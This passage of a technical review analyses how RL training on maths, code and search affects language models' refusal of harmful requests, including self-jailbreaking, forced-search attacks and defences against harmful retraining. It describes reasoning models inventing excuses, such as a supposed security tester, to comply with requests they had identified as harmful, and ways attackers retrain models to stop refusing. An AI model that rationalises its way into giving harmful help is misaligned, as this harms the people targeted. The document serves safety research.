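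Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, but they found a weaker correlation (0.52) between forgetting and KL divergence. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a KL divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number, yet its average score on other tasks rose slightly. After SFT on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, the same model had a smaller divergence, 39.3, but its average on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. KL divergence on the training task therefore doesn't reliably predict side effects when the training tasks differ.

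Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in their experiments, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Fine-tuning on answers the model generated anew for each pass over the data caused little forgetting, which supports the idea that forgetting depends most on where the training data comes from. However, in a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, RL also caused forgetting when the target was far from the model's starting distribution.

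These studies measure average performance, so they don't contradict the instruction-following results. Wei and colleagues' models also did better on average, and the losses appeared only in repeated sampling. An unchanged benchmark score is good evidence that a common behaviour has survived, but a response that appears once in 20 attempts could disappear with little effect on the score.

Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but reported them only as part of an average. After GRPO on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over five other tasks rose by 0.5 points, whereas it fell by 36.4 points after SFT. That 0.5-point rise could still include a five-point fall on one safety benchmark if the other four scores rose by about two points each.

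Cheng and colleagues report the same two benchmarks separately, for models trained by RL on maths alone. The score is refusal accuracy, in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | After maths RL | After maths SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | WildJailbreak | 27.3 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
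| Gemma-3-12B-IT | WildGuardTest | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Maths RL weakened safety behaviour in the Qwen base model, where both scores fell by about eight points. In Gemma, which had already been instruction-tuned, the scores fell by less than two points, which could be noise. SFT on maths weakened safety behaviour far more in both models, although its training data also contained no harmful requests.

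The Qwen result is poor evidence for sharpening. Cheng and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Sharpening each next-token distribution makes that token even more likely, so it would leave every response unchanged. Training must have changed which token was most likely at some points, as it would if a preference for answering had spread from maths. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses could also change which token is most likely, so these scores don't rule out that kind of sharpening.

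They also trained with an upper clipping bound of 1.28, the Clip-Higher setting that kept entropy high in Jin and colleagues' runs, so the drop in the Qwen model's safety scores may have happened without any entropy collapse. They published no entropy curve to check this.

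## What happens to refusal after training on maths and code

If the hypothesis is right, a model should refuse harmful requests less often after RLVR on maths and code than before it. Several studies have made this comparison or a close one, but they did not report policy entropy. No published study appears to track both entropy and refusal of harmful requests over the same training run. The available results can therefore show whether refusal falls, but they give only indirect evidence on whether entropy collapse is the cause.

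### Harmful answers before and after RLVR

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tested eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models against the models they were trained from. Six were trained with RLVR, five on maths and one on code. The other two were trained on written maths reasoning with SFT. Two of the RLVR models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained base models on about 8,000 maths problems, and Cho and colleagues trained three more with a similar recipe.

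Each model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. BeaverTails, the largest, supplied 1,000 prompts on many kinds of harm. The others covered hate speech, physical safety, harmful questions and polarising topics such as immigration. A HarmBench classifier labelled each response as harmful or not, and another model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

With all models and prompts pooled, the rate of harmful answers fell by 0.032 after RLVR (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041) and rose by 0.248 after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety guardrails.

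The results for individual models are less uniform. The last column below combines the five sets, counting every prompt equally:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers on BeaverTails (%) | Change over all five sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 |
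| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 |

Across the six RLVR comparisons, harmful answers fell by 3.3 points on average, close to the pooled figure. But the whole decrease comes from the two comparisons that used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised base model that answered most of the prompts harmfully before training. In the other four, harmful answers rose by 2.4 points on average. Those four include all three comparisons that started from an instruction-tuned model, which had been trained to refuse and so could lose that behaviour.

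SFT damaged refusal far more than RLVR did in the same 32B model, but it also improved the model's maths far more. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3% in the two SFT models, but only to 16.7% after RLVR, a gain of one problem out of 30. An RLVR run that hardly changed the model's maths ability is weak evidence about what a longer or more effective run would do to refusal. The SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B is a better test, because its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 78.2%. Its share of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 percentage points.

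### Comparing these changes with sharpening

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to about one BeaverTails prompt in ten before training and to more of them afterwards, an increase of nearly four standard errors. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers were harmful before training, and harmful answers became rarer afterwards. Both changes are the opposite of what sharpening would normally do, which is to make uncommon answers rarer and majority answers more common.

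Sharpening can make the less common response more common on average if the starting probabilities differ enough between prompts. Suppose the 32B model had a 63% chance of answering harmfully on 16% of the prompts and never did so on the rest. Its average would be about 10%, and strong sharpening would raise it to 16%. Similarly, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B result could come from a model that always answered 38% of the prompts harmfully and answered the others harmfully 40% of the time. Sharpening therefore remains a possible explanation, but each model would have to start with a convenient pattern of probabilities across prompts, and Cho and colleagues did not measure those probabilities.

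Selection cannot act directly on these prompts because they earned no reward. A preference for answering learned on maths could still carry over to them, and harmful answers should then become more common in every model. This fits four of the six RLVR comparisons. It fits the 32B model less well, because that model's entire increase in harmful answers came from BeaverTails. On the other 418 prompts, harmful answers went from about 40 to 39, whereas an increase as large as the one on BeaverTails would have added about 24.

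The Qwen2.5-Math-7B result may not involve refusal. HarmBench's classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a model can improve its rating by giving less useful answers without refusing. After training with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell by 24.6 percentage points, but the average harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. A plain refusal should score close to 0, so if a quarter of the answers had turned into refusals, the average should have dropped by about 0.7. The model probably gave vaguer or less competent answers instead. It also solved only 57.8% of MATH500, down from 63.6% before training.

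### What the test could have missed

Cho and colleagues started every response with "Let's think step by step" and had the model continue from there. In Wei and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, the largest changes after maths training were at the first token, and many chat models' refusals depend on their first few words. Fixing the opening therefore makes it much harder to see whether training affects refusal by changing those words. When Cho and colleagues left the phrase out for their 32B RLVR model, its harmfulness scores changed, but they did not repeat all the before-and-after comparisons without it.

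Both tests also sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely even before training. If a model is choosing between two tokens and one has a 1% probability, this temperature lowers that probability to about 0.05%. A kind of response that was rare before training would therefore hardly appear in either test. Raising the temperature to 0.8 and 1.0 did not increase harmfulness scores for the 32B RLVR model, but only the trained model was checked this way.

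Training stopped early, but entropy could still have collapsed, since Cui and colleagues found that most of the fall in entropy happens near the beginning of a run. Stopping early could have prevented other losses, because rare solutions to maths problems can keep disappearing long after accuracy levels off. Without entropy measurements, we can't tell whether entropy collapsed in these six models, or by how much.

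### A proof that leaves out transfer

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should preserve safety. In their simplified model, the language model first chooses a path $r$ for prompt $x$ and then writes an answer along it. Each path has a fixed probability of success, $g_x(r)$, and a fixed probability of being safe, $s_x(r)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

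$$p^*(r\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Successful paths gain weight, as in Dymetman's formula for a 0-or-1 reward. Writing $w_x(r)$ for the factor $e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$, the change in the probability of a safe answer is

$$\Delta_x = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(s_x,\,w_x\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]}$$

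If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The proof finds the best policy for each prompt separately. If no response to a harmful request can earn reward, that policy scales the probability of every path by the same factor, so the model's behaviour on that request does not change. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and the objective averages the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts only, so it places no constraint on any other prompt. The theorem therefore cannot be evidence against the fourth premise, because it assumes that premise is false.

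For cases where success and safety are not independent, Cho and colleagues prove a worst-case bound:

$$|\Delta_x| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy is from the old one. It is easy to calculate if every path either always succeeds or always fails. Let $P$ be the starting model's success rate on the prompt. With a very weak KL penalty, the best policy drops all the failures and multiplies the probability of each success by $1/P$, which gives

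$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{P} - 1$$

If the model starts with a success rate of 90%, the bound allows safety to change by up to 33 percentage points, which is more than the pooled increase in harmful answers after SFT. The limit rises to 100 points at a starting rate of 50% and to 200 at 20%. A probability can't change by more than 100 points, so the bound gives no information when the starting rate is 50% or lower. Cho and colleagues used penalty strengths of 0.0001 and 0.001, which are small enough for this calculation to apply almost exactly.

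They also use the theory to explain why the choice of algorithm had little effect on their harmfulness scores, since GRPO and REINFORCE++ have the same ideal solution. But the two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by nearly 12 points in their rate of harmful answers.

### One base model trained with different rewards

The open model family Olmo 3 allows a comparison between kinds of RL training. Its developers applied RL directly to the 7B base model, without instruction tuning first, and released several versions as RL-Zero. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the maths version trained on 13,300 problems, excluding any that the base model had solved in all eight attempts.

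Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints. Each model gave one greedy answer to 1,200 harmful prompts from the AILuminate benchmark and 436 from SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer gave substantive help. For SORRY-Bench, they also used the benchmark's own judge, which is stricter about what counts as safe. The table shows the percentage of prompts that received an unsafe answer from the base model and the five RL-Zero versions:

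| Model | AILuminate, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.4 | 39.0 | 55.4 |
| Maths | 39.2 | 35.1 | 44.1 |
| Code | 32.8 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| Instruction following | 13.9 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| Mixture | 25.8 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| General chat | 59.3 | 55.7 | 89.0 |

Maths training had no consistent effect. With Claude as judge, unsafe answers rose by 3.8 points on AILuminate and fell by 3.9 on SORRY-Bench, but both changes were smaller than two standard errors. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the fall on that benchmark was 11 points. After training on code, unsafe answers were less common than in the base model on both benchmarks.

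The comparison with the base model is unreliable because the base model received each request as plain text to continue, whereas the RL-Zero versions used chat templates. As the earlier Pythia example showed, the text around a harmful request can greatly change how often a base model refuses. Comparing the RL-Zero versions with each other largely avoids this problem. They started from the same weights, yet their rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate ranges from 13.9% after training on instruction following to 59.3% after training on general chat.

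Sharpening does not explain this range well. If it only amplified whichever response the base model already preferred, we would expect the versions to move in broadly the same direction. Sharpening individual next-token choices would not change greedy answers. The versions more likely differ because their training data and rewards favoured different things. If fuller answers to chat requests earned more reward, for example, the model could have learned a habit of answering that carried over to harmful requests. Latif and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for why training on instruction following gave so few unsafe answers.

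The maths result also limits what we can conclude from Wang and colleagues' experiments with fixed openings. RLVR made the "Okay" opening common in maths answers, and that opening makes Olmo refuse. If it had become equally common in answers to harmful requests, unsafe answers should have dropped sharply on both benchmarks. They did not, although the different chat template could have interfered with an effect that depends on spacing.

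The other six checkpoints come from two pipelines, Instruct and Think, that each apply SFT, then DPO (which trains on people's preferences), then RL. RL therefore started from models that had already learned to refuse. In the Think pipeline, RL reduced unsafe answers from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate and from 12.2% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench. In the Instruct pipeline, unsafe answers went from 8.9% to 9.8% on AILuminate and from 5.3% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, changes small enough to be noise. The clearer increases in unsafe answers came earlier, between SFT and DPO.

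Sharpening whole responses would normally make already uncommon unsafe answers even rarer. But the RL data for the Think pipeline included general chat and instruction following as well as code, so the rewards could also have reinforced safer answers directly. These stages are therefore better evidence that refusal can persist through RL than that entropy collapse strengthens refusal.

### Training a chat model to search

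In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The models already refused most harmful requests before this training. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a known one, which a program can check, as with maths and code.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on 871 harmful instructions with greedy decoding. Another language model rated how strongly each response refused, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 100:

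| Model | Search tool | Refusal score before RL | Refusal score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Local copy of Wikipedia | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Web | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Local copy of Wikipedia | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Web | 98.8 | 97.2 |

Refusal hardly changed with local search and weakened slightly with web search. Since refusal was already the usual response, sharpening should leave it about the same or increase it slightly. That fits the local-search results but not the fall of almost five points for Qwen with web search. Each configuration had only one training run, so that fall might not recur.

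The models' searches changed more than their refusals. Yang and colleagues forced the models to begin their responses with a search, either by instructing them to or by writing the opening for them. The trained models then often searched for almost exactly the harmful information requested, and kept refining the query until they found an answer. In one version of this test with local search, the safety score of the trained Qwen model's queries dropped from 72.3 to 22.7.

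Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that scores fall by up to 68.6% relative to the instruction-tuned models. That figure is the fall from 72.3 to 22.7, which compares the trained model with itself, with and without the forced search. An instruction-tuned Qwen without search training scored 37.0 in a similar test, so the training seems to account for only part of the fall. The two models differ even less in their refusal scores when forced to search. The instruction-tuned model scored 75.3, and the trained model scored between 71.5 and 79.4, depending on how the researchers forced the search.

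Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward favours search queries that closely match the question, because these tend to find the answer. In this account, the reward selects for the habit on the training questions and the model carries it over to harmful requests, which doesn't require entropy to fall. They also found that a response can include a refusal and still be unsafe. When they made the trained Qwen model begin with a refusal and then search, its refusal score stayed at 92.5, but the safety score of the whole response dropped from 89.5 to 70.9.

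### A general increase in compliance

Some reasoning models refuse far less than the models they came from. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave nine reasoning models 313 plainly harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the prompts, compared with fewer than 5% for the non-reasoning models used for comparison.

Yong and Bach found that the models' reasoning often included justifications for complying with harmful requests, a pattern they call self-jailbreaking. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model first described this as a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and finally wrote the plan. The user had mentioned no such purpose. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In over 85%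 of those cases, the reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful.

They argue that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and that the excuses then make a harmful request seem less harmful to it. They tested this mainly in s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 examples of written reasoning. They found a direction associated with compliance by comparing the original Qwen model's internal activity when it complied with its activity when it refused. On harmful prompts, s1.1-7B was on the compliant side of this direction before it generated any text, whereas the original model was on the refusing side.

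In 102 examples of self-jailbreaking, the sentence containing the excuse raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered a similar measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, both measures stayed almost the same. Artificially increasing perceived harmfulness after the excuse made the model refuse more often. This is good evidence that the excuses affect the answer, at least in s1.1-7B.

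But s1.1-7B learned by imitation, and so did most of the other models:

| Training | Models |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B), DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen-7B and Llama-8B |
| Imitation followed by RL, or both | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |
| RL only | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
| Not known | rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B |

Yong and Bach describe Nemotron in their main text as trained only by RL, but they explain in a footnote that its RL started from an R1-distilled model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that two other R1-distilled models often complied with harmful requests, so Nemotron could have stopped refusing such requests before RL began.

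UniReason, trained by RL on 47,000 maths problems, is therefore the only clear example of a large loss of refusals after RL alone. Yong and Bach say it started from Qwen3 14B, but not whether that was the base or the chat version. If it was the base version, a comparison with a chat model would count the effect of missing safety training as refusals lost during RL. They also count an answer as harmful if it contains even one useful detail, a much lower threshold than HarmBench's. Both the comparison and the threshold could make the loss look larger than the changes Cho and colleagues measured.

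The two studies agree that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserves a model's original behaviour less well than RL does. In Cho and colleagues' results, s1.1-32B, which was trained with SFT, gave harmful answers to half of the BeaverTails prompts, over three times as many as the RLVR model with the same starting point. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares SFT, GRPO-style RL and distillation from a stronger model, and finds that SFT preserves the original behaviour least. However, SFT made models refuse *harmless* prompts much more often there, which is not what we would expect if it simply made them more compliant.

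Writing out reasoning may reduce refusal even without further training. Qwen3 models let users switch visible reasoning on or off, and Latif and colleagues tested both settings on the same weights. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points across all four model sizes tested. Because the weights were the same, neither sharpening nor selection during training could have caused the difference. Any before-and-after comparison in which only the trained model reasons at length would therefore mix this effect with the effect of training.

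A general increase in compliance would make refusal less likely on every prompt, whereas sharpening would cause the polarisation described earlier. Telling the two apart requires many responses to each prompt before and after RLVR. Latif and colleagues and Yang and colleagues recorded one greedy answer per prompt, and Cho and colleagues' standard errors are consistent with one sampled answer per prompt. None of these results can therefore show whether occasional refusals disappeared.

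## What entropy-preserving techniques do to safety

The fifth premise also implies that training which keeps entropy up will preserve refusal. A direct test would compare refusal of harmful requests after two maths or code runs that differ only in how they control entropy. No published study appears to have done this. Cheng and colleagues measured refusal after maths training with Clip-Higher, but without a matching run at the default setting. Jin and colleagues varied entropy control and found that higher entropy on maths didn't protect rare successes at instruction following, but they didn't test refusal. Cho and colleagues compared the safety of models trained with two algorithms, but didn't report entropy.

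The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the mathematics of the techniques and from experiments that changed entropy on harmful prompts rather than on maths problems.

### How an entropy bonus acts on a refusal

An entropy bonus adds the entropy of each next-token distribution, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximises. It takes no account of what the tokens mean. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability $p$ and that one early token decides the matter. If $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of refusal, the slope of the entropy is

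$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -\,p(1-p)\,z$$

The slope is negative whenever the model refuses more often than it complies. For a model that refuses with probability 0.95, the slope is −0.14, so the bonus makes compliance more likely. For a model that refuses with probability 0.2, the slope is +0.22, so the bonus makes refusal more likely. An entropy bonus therefore protects refusal only where the third premise holds.

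Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out where this ends if a KL penalty opposes the bonus and every response earns the same reward. With $\lambda_H$ as the strength of the bonus and $\lambda_{KL}$ as the strength of the penalty, the best policy raises the starting probabilities to the power

$$a = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H}$$

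and rescales them. This is the sharpening formula again, but with a power below 1, so it flattens the distribution. Applied to the choice between refusing and complying, it gives:

| Strength of the bonus relative to the penalty | Power $a$ | Refusal rate, starting at 95% | Refusal rate, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| One quarter | 0.8 | 91.3% | 24.8% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 81.3% | 33.3% |
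| Bonus only | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With equal strengths, the model that refused 95% of the time would comply nearly four times as often as before.

The result is worse for refusal if the formula applies to whole responses, because there are usually more ways to comply than to refuse. With the earlier invented counts of 10 refusal texts and 1,000 compliant ones, equal strengths would lower a 95% refusal rate to about 30%.

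All of these figures apply only if the harmful prompt is in the training batch. Maths training contains no such prompts, so an entropy bonus flattens the distribution of responses to maths problems. It can affect refusal only through the shared weights, and nobody has measured how much of the flattening carries over to harmful prompts.

### Why bonuses are unstable in language models

Developers of reasoning models often avoid entropy bonuses for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Magistral*, a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried the same bonus coefficient on two datasets with a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only maths, but rose far too high when it included both maths and code. They used Clip-Higher instead and adjusted its upper bound by hand during training to keep entropy steady.

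A small change in the coefficient can have a similar effect. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that entropy exploded by step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. In an example from the exploded model, the distribution for the first token of a maths answer was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the text that followed was mostly meaningless. If the same thing happened on harmful prompts, the model would lose both the opening words that usually lead to a refusal and the ability to give a useful answer.

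Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain the problem by the size of the vocabulary. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, and at most positions only a few of them make sense. The cheapest way to raise entropy is to give a tiny amount of probability to each of the others. If these invalid tokens receive a total probability of $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance that a response of $T$ tokens avoids them all is

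$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, a 30-token refusal has a 97% chance of staying coherent, a 500-token answer has a 61% chance, and an 8,192-token chain of reasoning has a 0.03% chance. (This calculation assumes that any invalid token ruins the whole response, which is too strict, since language models sometimes recover from a bad word.) So a leak of this kind would spoil long harmful answers much more often than short refusals. A safety benchmark could then record fewer harmful answers even though the language model refused no more often.

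Their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fit this account. On maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, a mild bonus improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus they tried reduced it. On the Countdown number puzzle with a limit of 512 tokens, their strongest bonus lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 0%.

The better version of their remedy computes entropy only over the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. Compared with training without any bonus, this raised accuracy from 57.0% to 58.3% on maths and from 64.1% to 67.0% on Countdown. On a harmful prompt in the batch, the restricted bonus would have no effect on a refusal with probability 0.995, because the set would contain only the refusing token. If the refusal had probability 0.95, the set would also contain the complying token, and the bonus would push the two probabilities closer together.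 The restricted bonus would therefore still weaken refusals that are likely but not nearly certain.

Huang and colleagues also trained on a general preference task that they label "helpful and harmless". The ordinary bonus slightly lowered the 1.5B model's average reward, from 3.24 to 3.19, and the restricted version raised it to 3.88. The reward came from a model that scored the overall quality of answers to general instructions, not refusal, and training optimised that score directly.

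### What a KL penalty can protect

A KL penalty pulls the model towards its starting distribution, not towards an even split. In the two-response example, if $z_0$ is the starting log-odds of refusal, a penalty of strength $\beta$ moves the log-odds in proportion to

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z_0 - z)$$

If a model's refusal rate has fallen from an initial 0.95 to 0.80, the KL penalty pushes it back up with a force of about 0.25$\beta$, whereas an entropy bonus would push it further down. The KL penalty is therefore the better safeguard for a model that already refuses well. But it equally preserves bad behaviour. If the refusal rate started at 0.2 and something raised it to 0.5, the penalty would pull it back down.

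But like the bonus, the penalty applies only to prompts in the batch, so during maths training it can protect refusal only by making the model change less overall. In the earlier transfer example, with an overlap of 0.5, maths training lowered refusal on a harmful prompt from 95% to 86%. If a penalty halved the movement on the maths problem, refusal would end at 91%. The model would also learn less maths if the penalty slowed useful changes as much as harmful ones.

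Developers often don't accept that trade-off. Rastogi and colleagues removed the penalty entirely because the model moved far from its starting point anyway and the penalty mainly hindered training. Wei and colleagues met a similar trade-off when they used a penalty to preserve maths ability. Dropping the penalty may not reduce average performance much, since Chen and colleagues found in *Retaining by Doing* that the penalty wasn't what made RL forget less than supervised fine-tuning.

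The Magistral report gives no refusal rates, although Magistral Medium would have been a good test case. Its training started from an instruction-tuned model, used no KL penalty, kept entropy up with Clip-Higher, and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.8% to 73.6%. The model's instruction-following score rose slightly, from 86.8 to 87.4.

Some evidence suggests that a KL penalty protects refusal behaviour when it applies to the right prompts. Safety training on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests often makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so in *Rethinking GRPO*, Chen and colleagues added a KL penalty on the harmless prompts only. In Qwen3-8B, wrongful refusals on a separate test set fell from 6.6% without the penalty to 1.2% with it. The penalty kept the model near its original tendency to answer, even on harmless prompts it had not trained on.

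The same approach could work in reverse for maths training. A developer could include some harmful prompts in the batch, give them no reward, and apply the KL penalty to them. That would keep the refusal rate near its starting level without restricting what the model learns about maths. Neither this paper nor the Magistral report tests the idea.

### Low entropy on harmful prompts

Chat models became safer in experiments that reduced their entropy on harmful prompts. We would expect the opposite if low entropy itself made refusals disappear.

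Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, first measured the entropy of four chat models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. Safe responses had lower entropy in every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. This supports the assumption that refusals are more formulaic than compliant answers.

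They then trained the models with GRPO on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset. The only reward was low entropy, so no person or program judged whether a response was safe. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that three of the models resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack, and their maths accuracy on MATH500:

| Model | Attacks resisted, before → after (%) | MATH500, before → after (%) |
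|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.3 → 99.1 | 49.0 → 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 95.6 → 100.0 | 42.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 84.7 → 98.7 | 66.3 → 66.4 |

Deliberately reducing entropy on harmful prompts nearly eliminated successful attacks. Sharpening would have this effect on models that already refuse most of the time. But the reward also favours responses with lower entropy per token, which are usually refusals, even on prompts where the model mostly complies. Maths RLVR does not favour formulaic text in this way. The experiment therefore shows that a model can have low entropy and refuse reliably, but not that an entropy collapse caused by maths training would improve safety.

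In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with weak refusal behaviour, on safety prompts, using rewards from a separate model. They rewarded good responses rather than low entropy, but entropy on harmful prompts still fell. The model's refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, rose from 26% to 66%, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.3% to 49.5%.

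They measured entropy at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but", where a reasoning model often changes direction. To make the comparison fair, they fed the same text, written by the original model, to each version:

| Version | Entropy on harmful prompts (bits) | Entropy on AIME 2024 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After supervised safety training | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After safety RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

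After RL, entropy at these words was 63% lower on harmful prompts but only 4% lower on maths. Monitoring only maths entropy would have missed almost the whole change. Entropy could also collapse on maths but change little on harmful prompts.

Jia and colleagues interpret the drop in entropy as less exploration of unsafe ideas. That is plausible, but the reward could have made the model refuse more often, with the lower entropy as a by-product. They also measured only a small part of the words in each response, and those words come from text that the trained model might no longer write.

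### Low entropy as a defence

Low entropy can also make refusal harder to remove. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, designed a defence for models that other people might retrain with RL to give harmful answers. If a model gives practically the same refusal every time, every sample earns the same reward and RL has nothing to reinforce. They prove a version of this for the size of the policy gradient:

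$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's responses, and $C$ is a constant. Cutting entropy to a hundredth of its value lowers the maximum size of the gradient to a tenth.

The defence has three parts:

- On 10,000 harmful prompts, GRPO rewards the model for low-entropy responses.
- On 800 harmless prompts, a KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.
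- A component called the Token Noiser spreads 1% of the probability at random over the tokens that the model would not normally choose on harmful prompts. If later training moves probability away from the refusal, it also amplifies this noise, and the output tends to turn into gibberish instead of useful harmful advice.

Feng and colleagues used four RL algorithms to retrain three chat models to give harmful answers. After retraining, unprotected models gave harmful answers to 43–57% of the requests in one benchmark and 68–86% in another. With the defence, the rate stayed below 2% in every case, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by 0.3%. Even before retraining, the defence reduced the rate of harmful answers on the first benchmark from 14% to zero for Qwen2.5-3B and from 8% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

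A simpler defence, which minimised entropy directly on the same kind of harmful prompts, worked much less well. After harmful retraining, Qwen2.5-3B with this defence answered 50% of the requests in the second benchmark harmfully, compared with 76% without protection. The low entropy did not carry over fully to harmful prompts that the defender had not used, so we shouldn't assume that low entropy on maths problems carries over strongly to harmful prompts.

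Keeping entropy high on harmful prompts could be a mistake for a model that refuses reliably. The model would immediately produce more compliant responses, and later harmful training would have more of them to reinforce.

### When there is no refusal left to reward

The gradient bound holds for any reward, so low entropy makes bad habits as hard to change as good ones. If a model always complies with some request, it never produces a refusal that safety training could reinforce.

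In *Rethinking GRPO*, Chen and colleagues calculate how often a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones. If each response is safe with probability $p$, the chance is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Only these mixed groups give GRPO a direction for its update. For a prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time, 83% of eight-response groups are mixed. If sharpening lowered that refusal rate to 1.5%, as in the earlier example with $a = 3$, only 11% would be mixed. Sampling 64 responses per group would raise that to 62%, but would take eight times as much sampling compute.

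The best safety argument for preserving entropy is that polarisation during maths training could make the remaining failures harder to fix with later safety RL, even if it left the average refusal rate unchanged.

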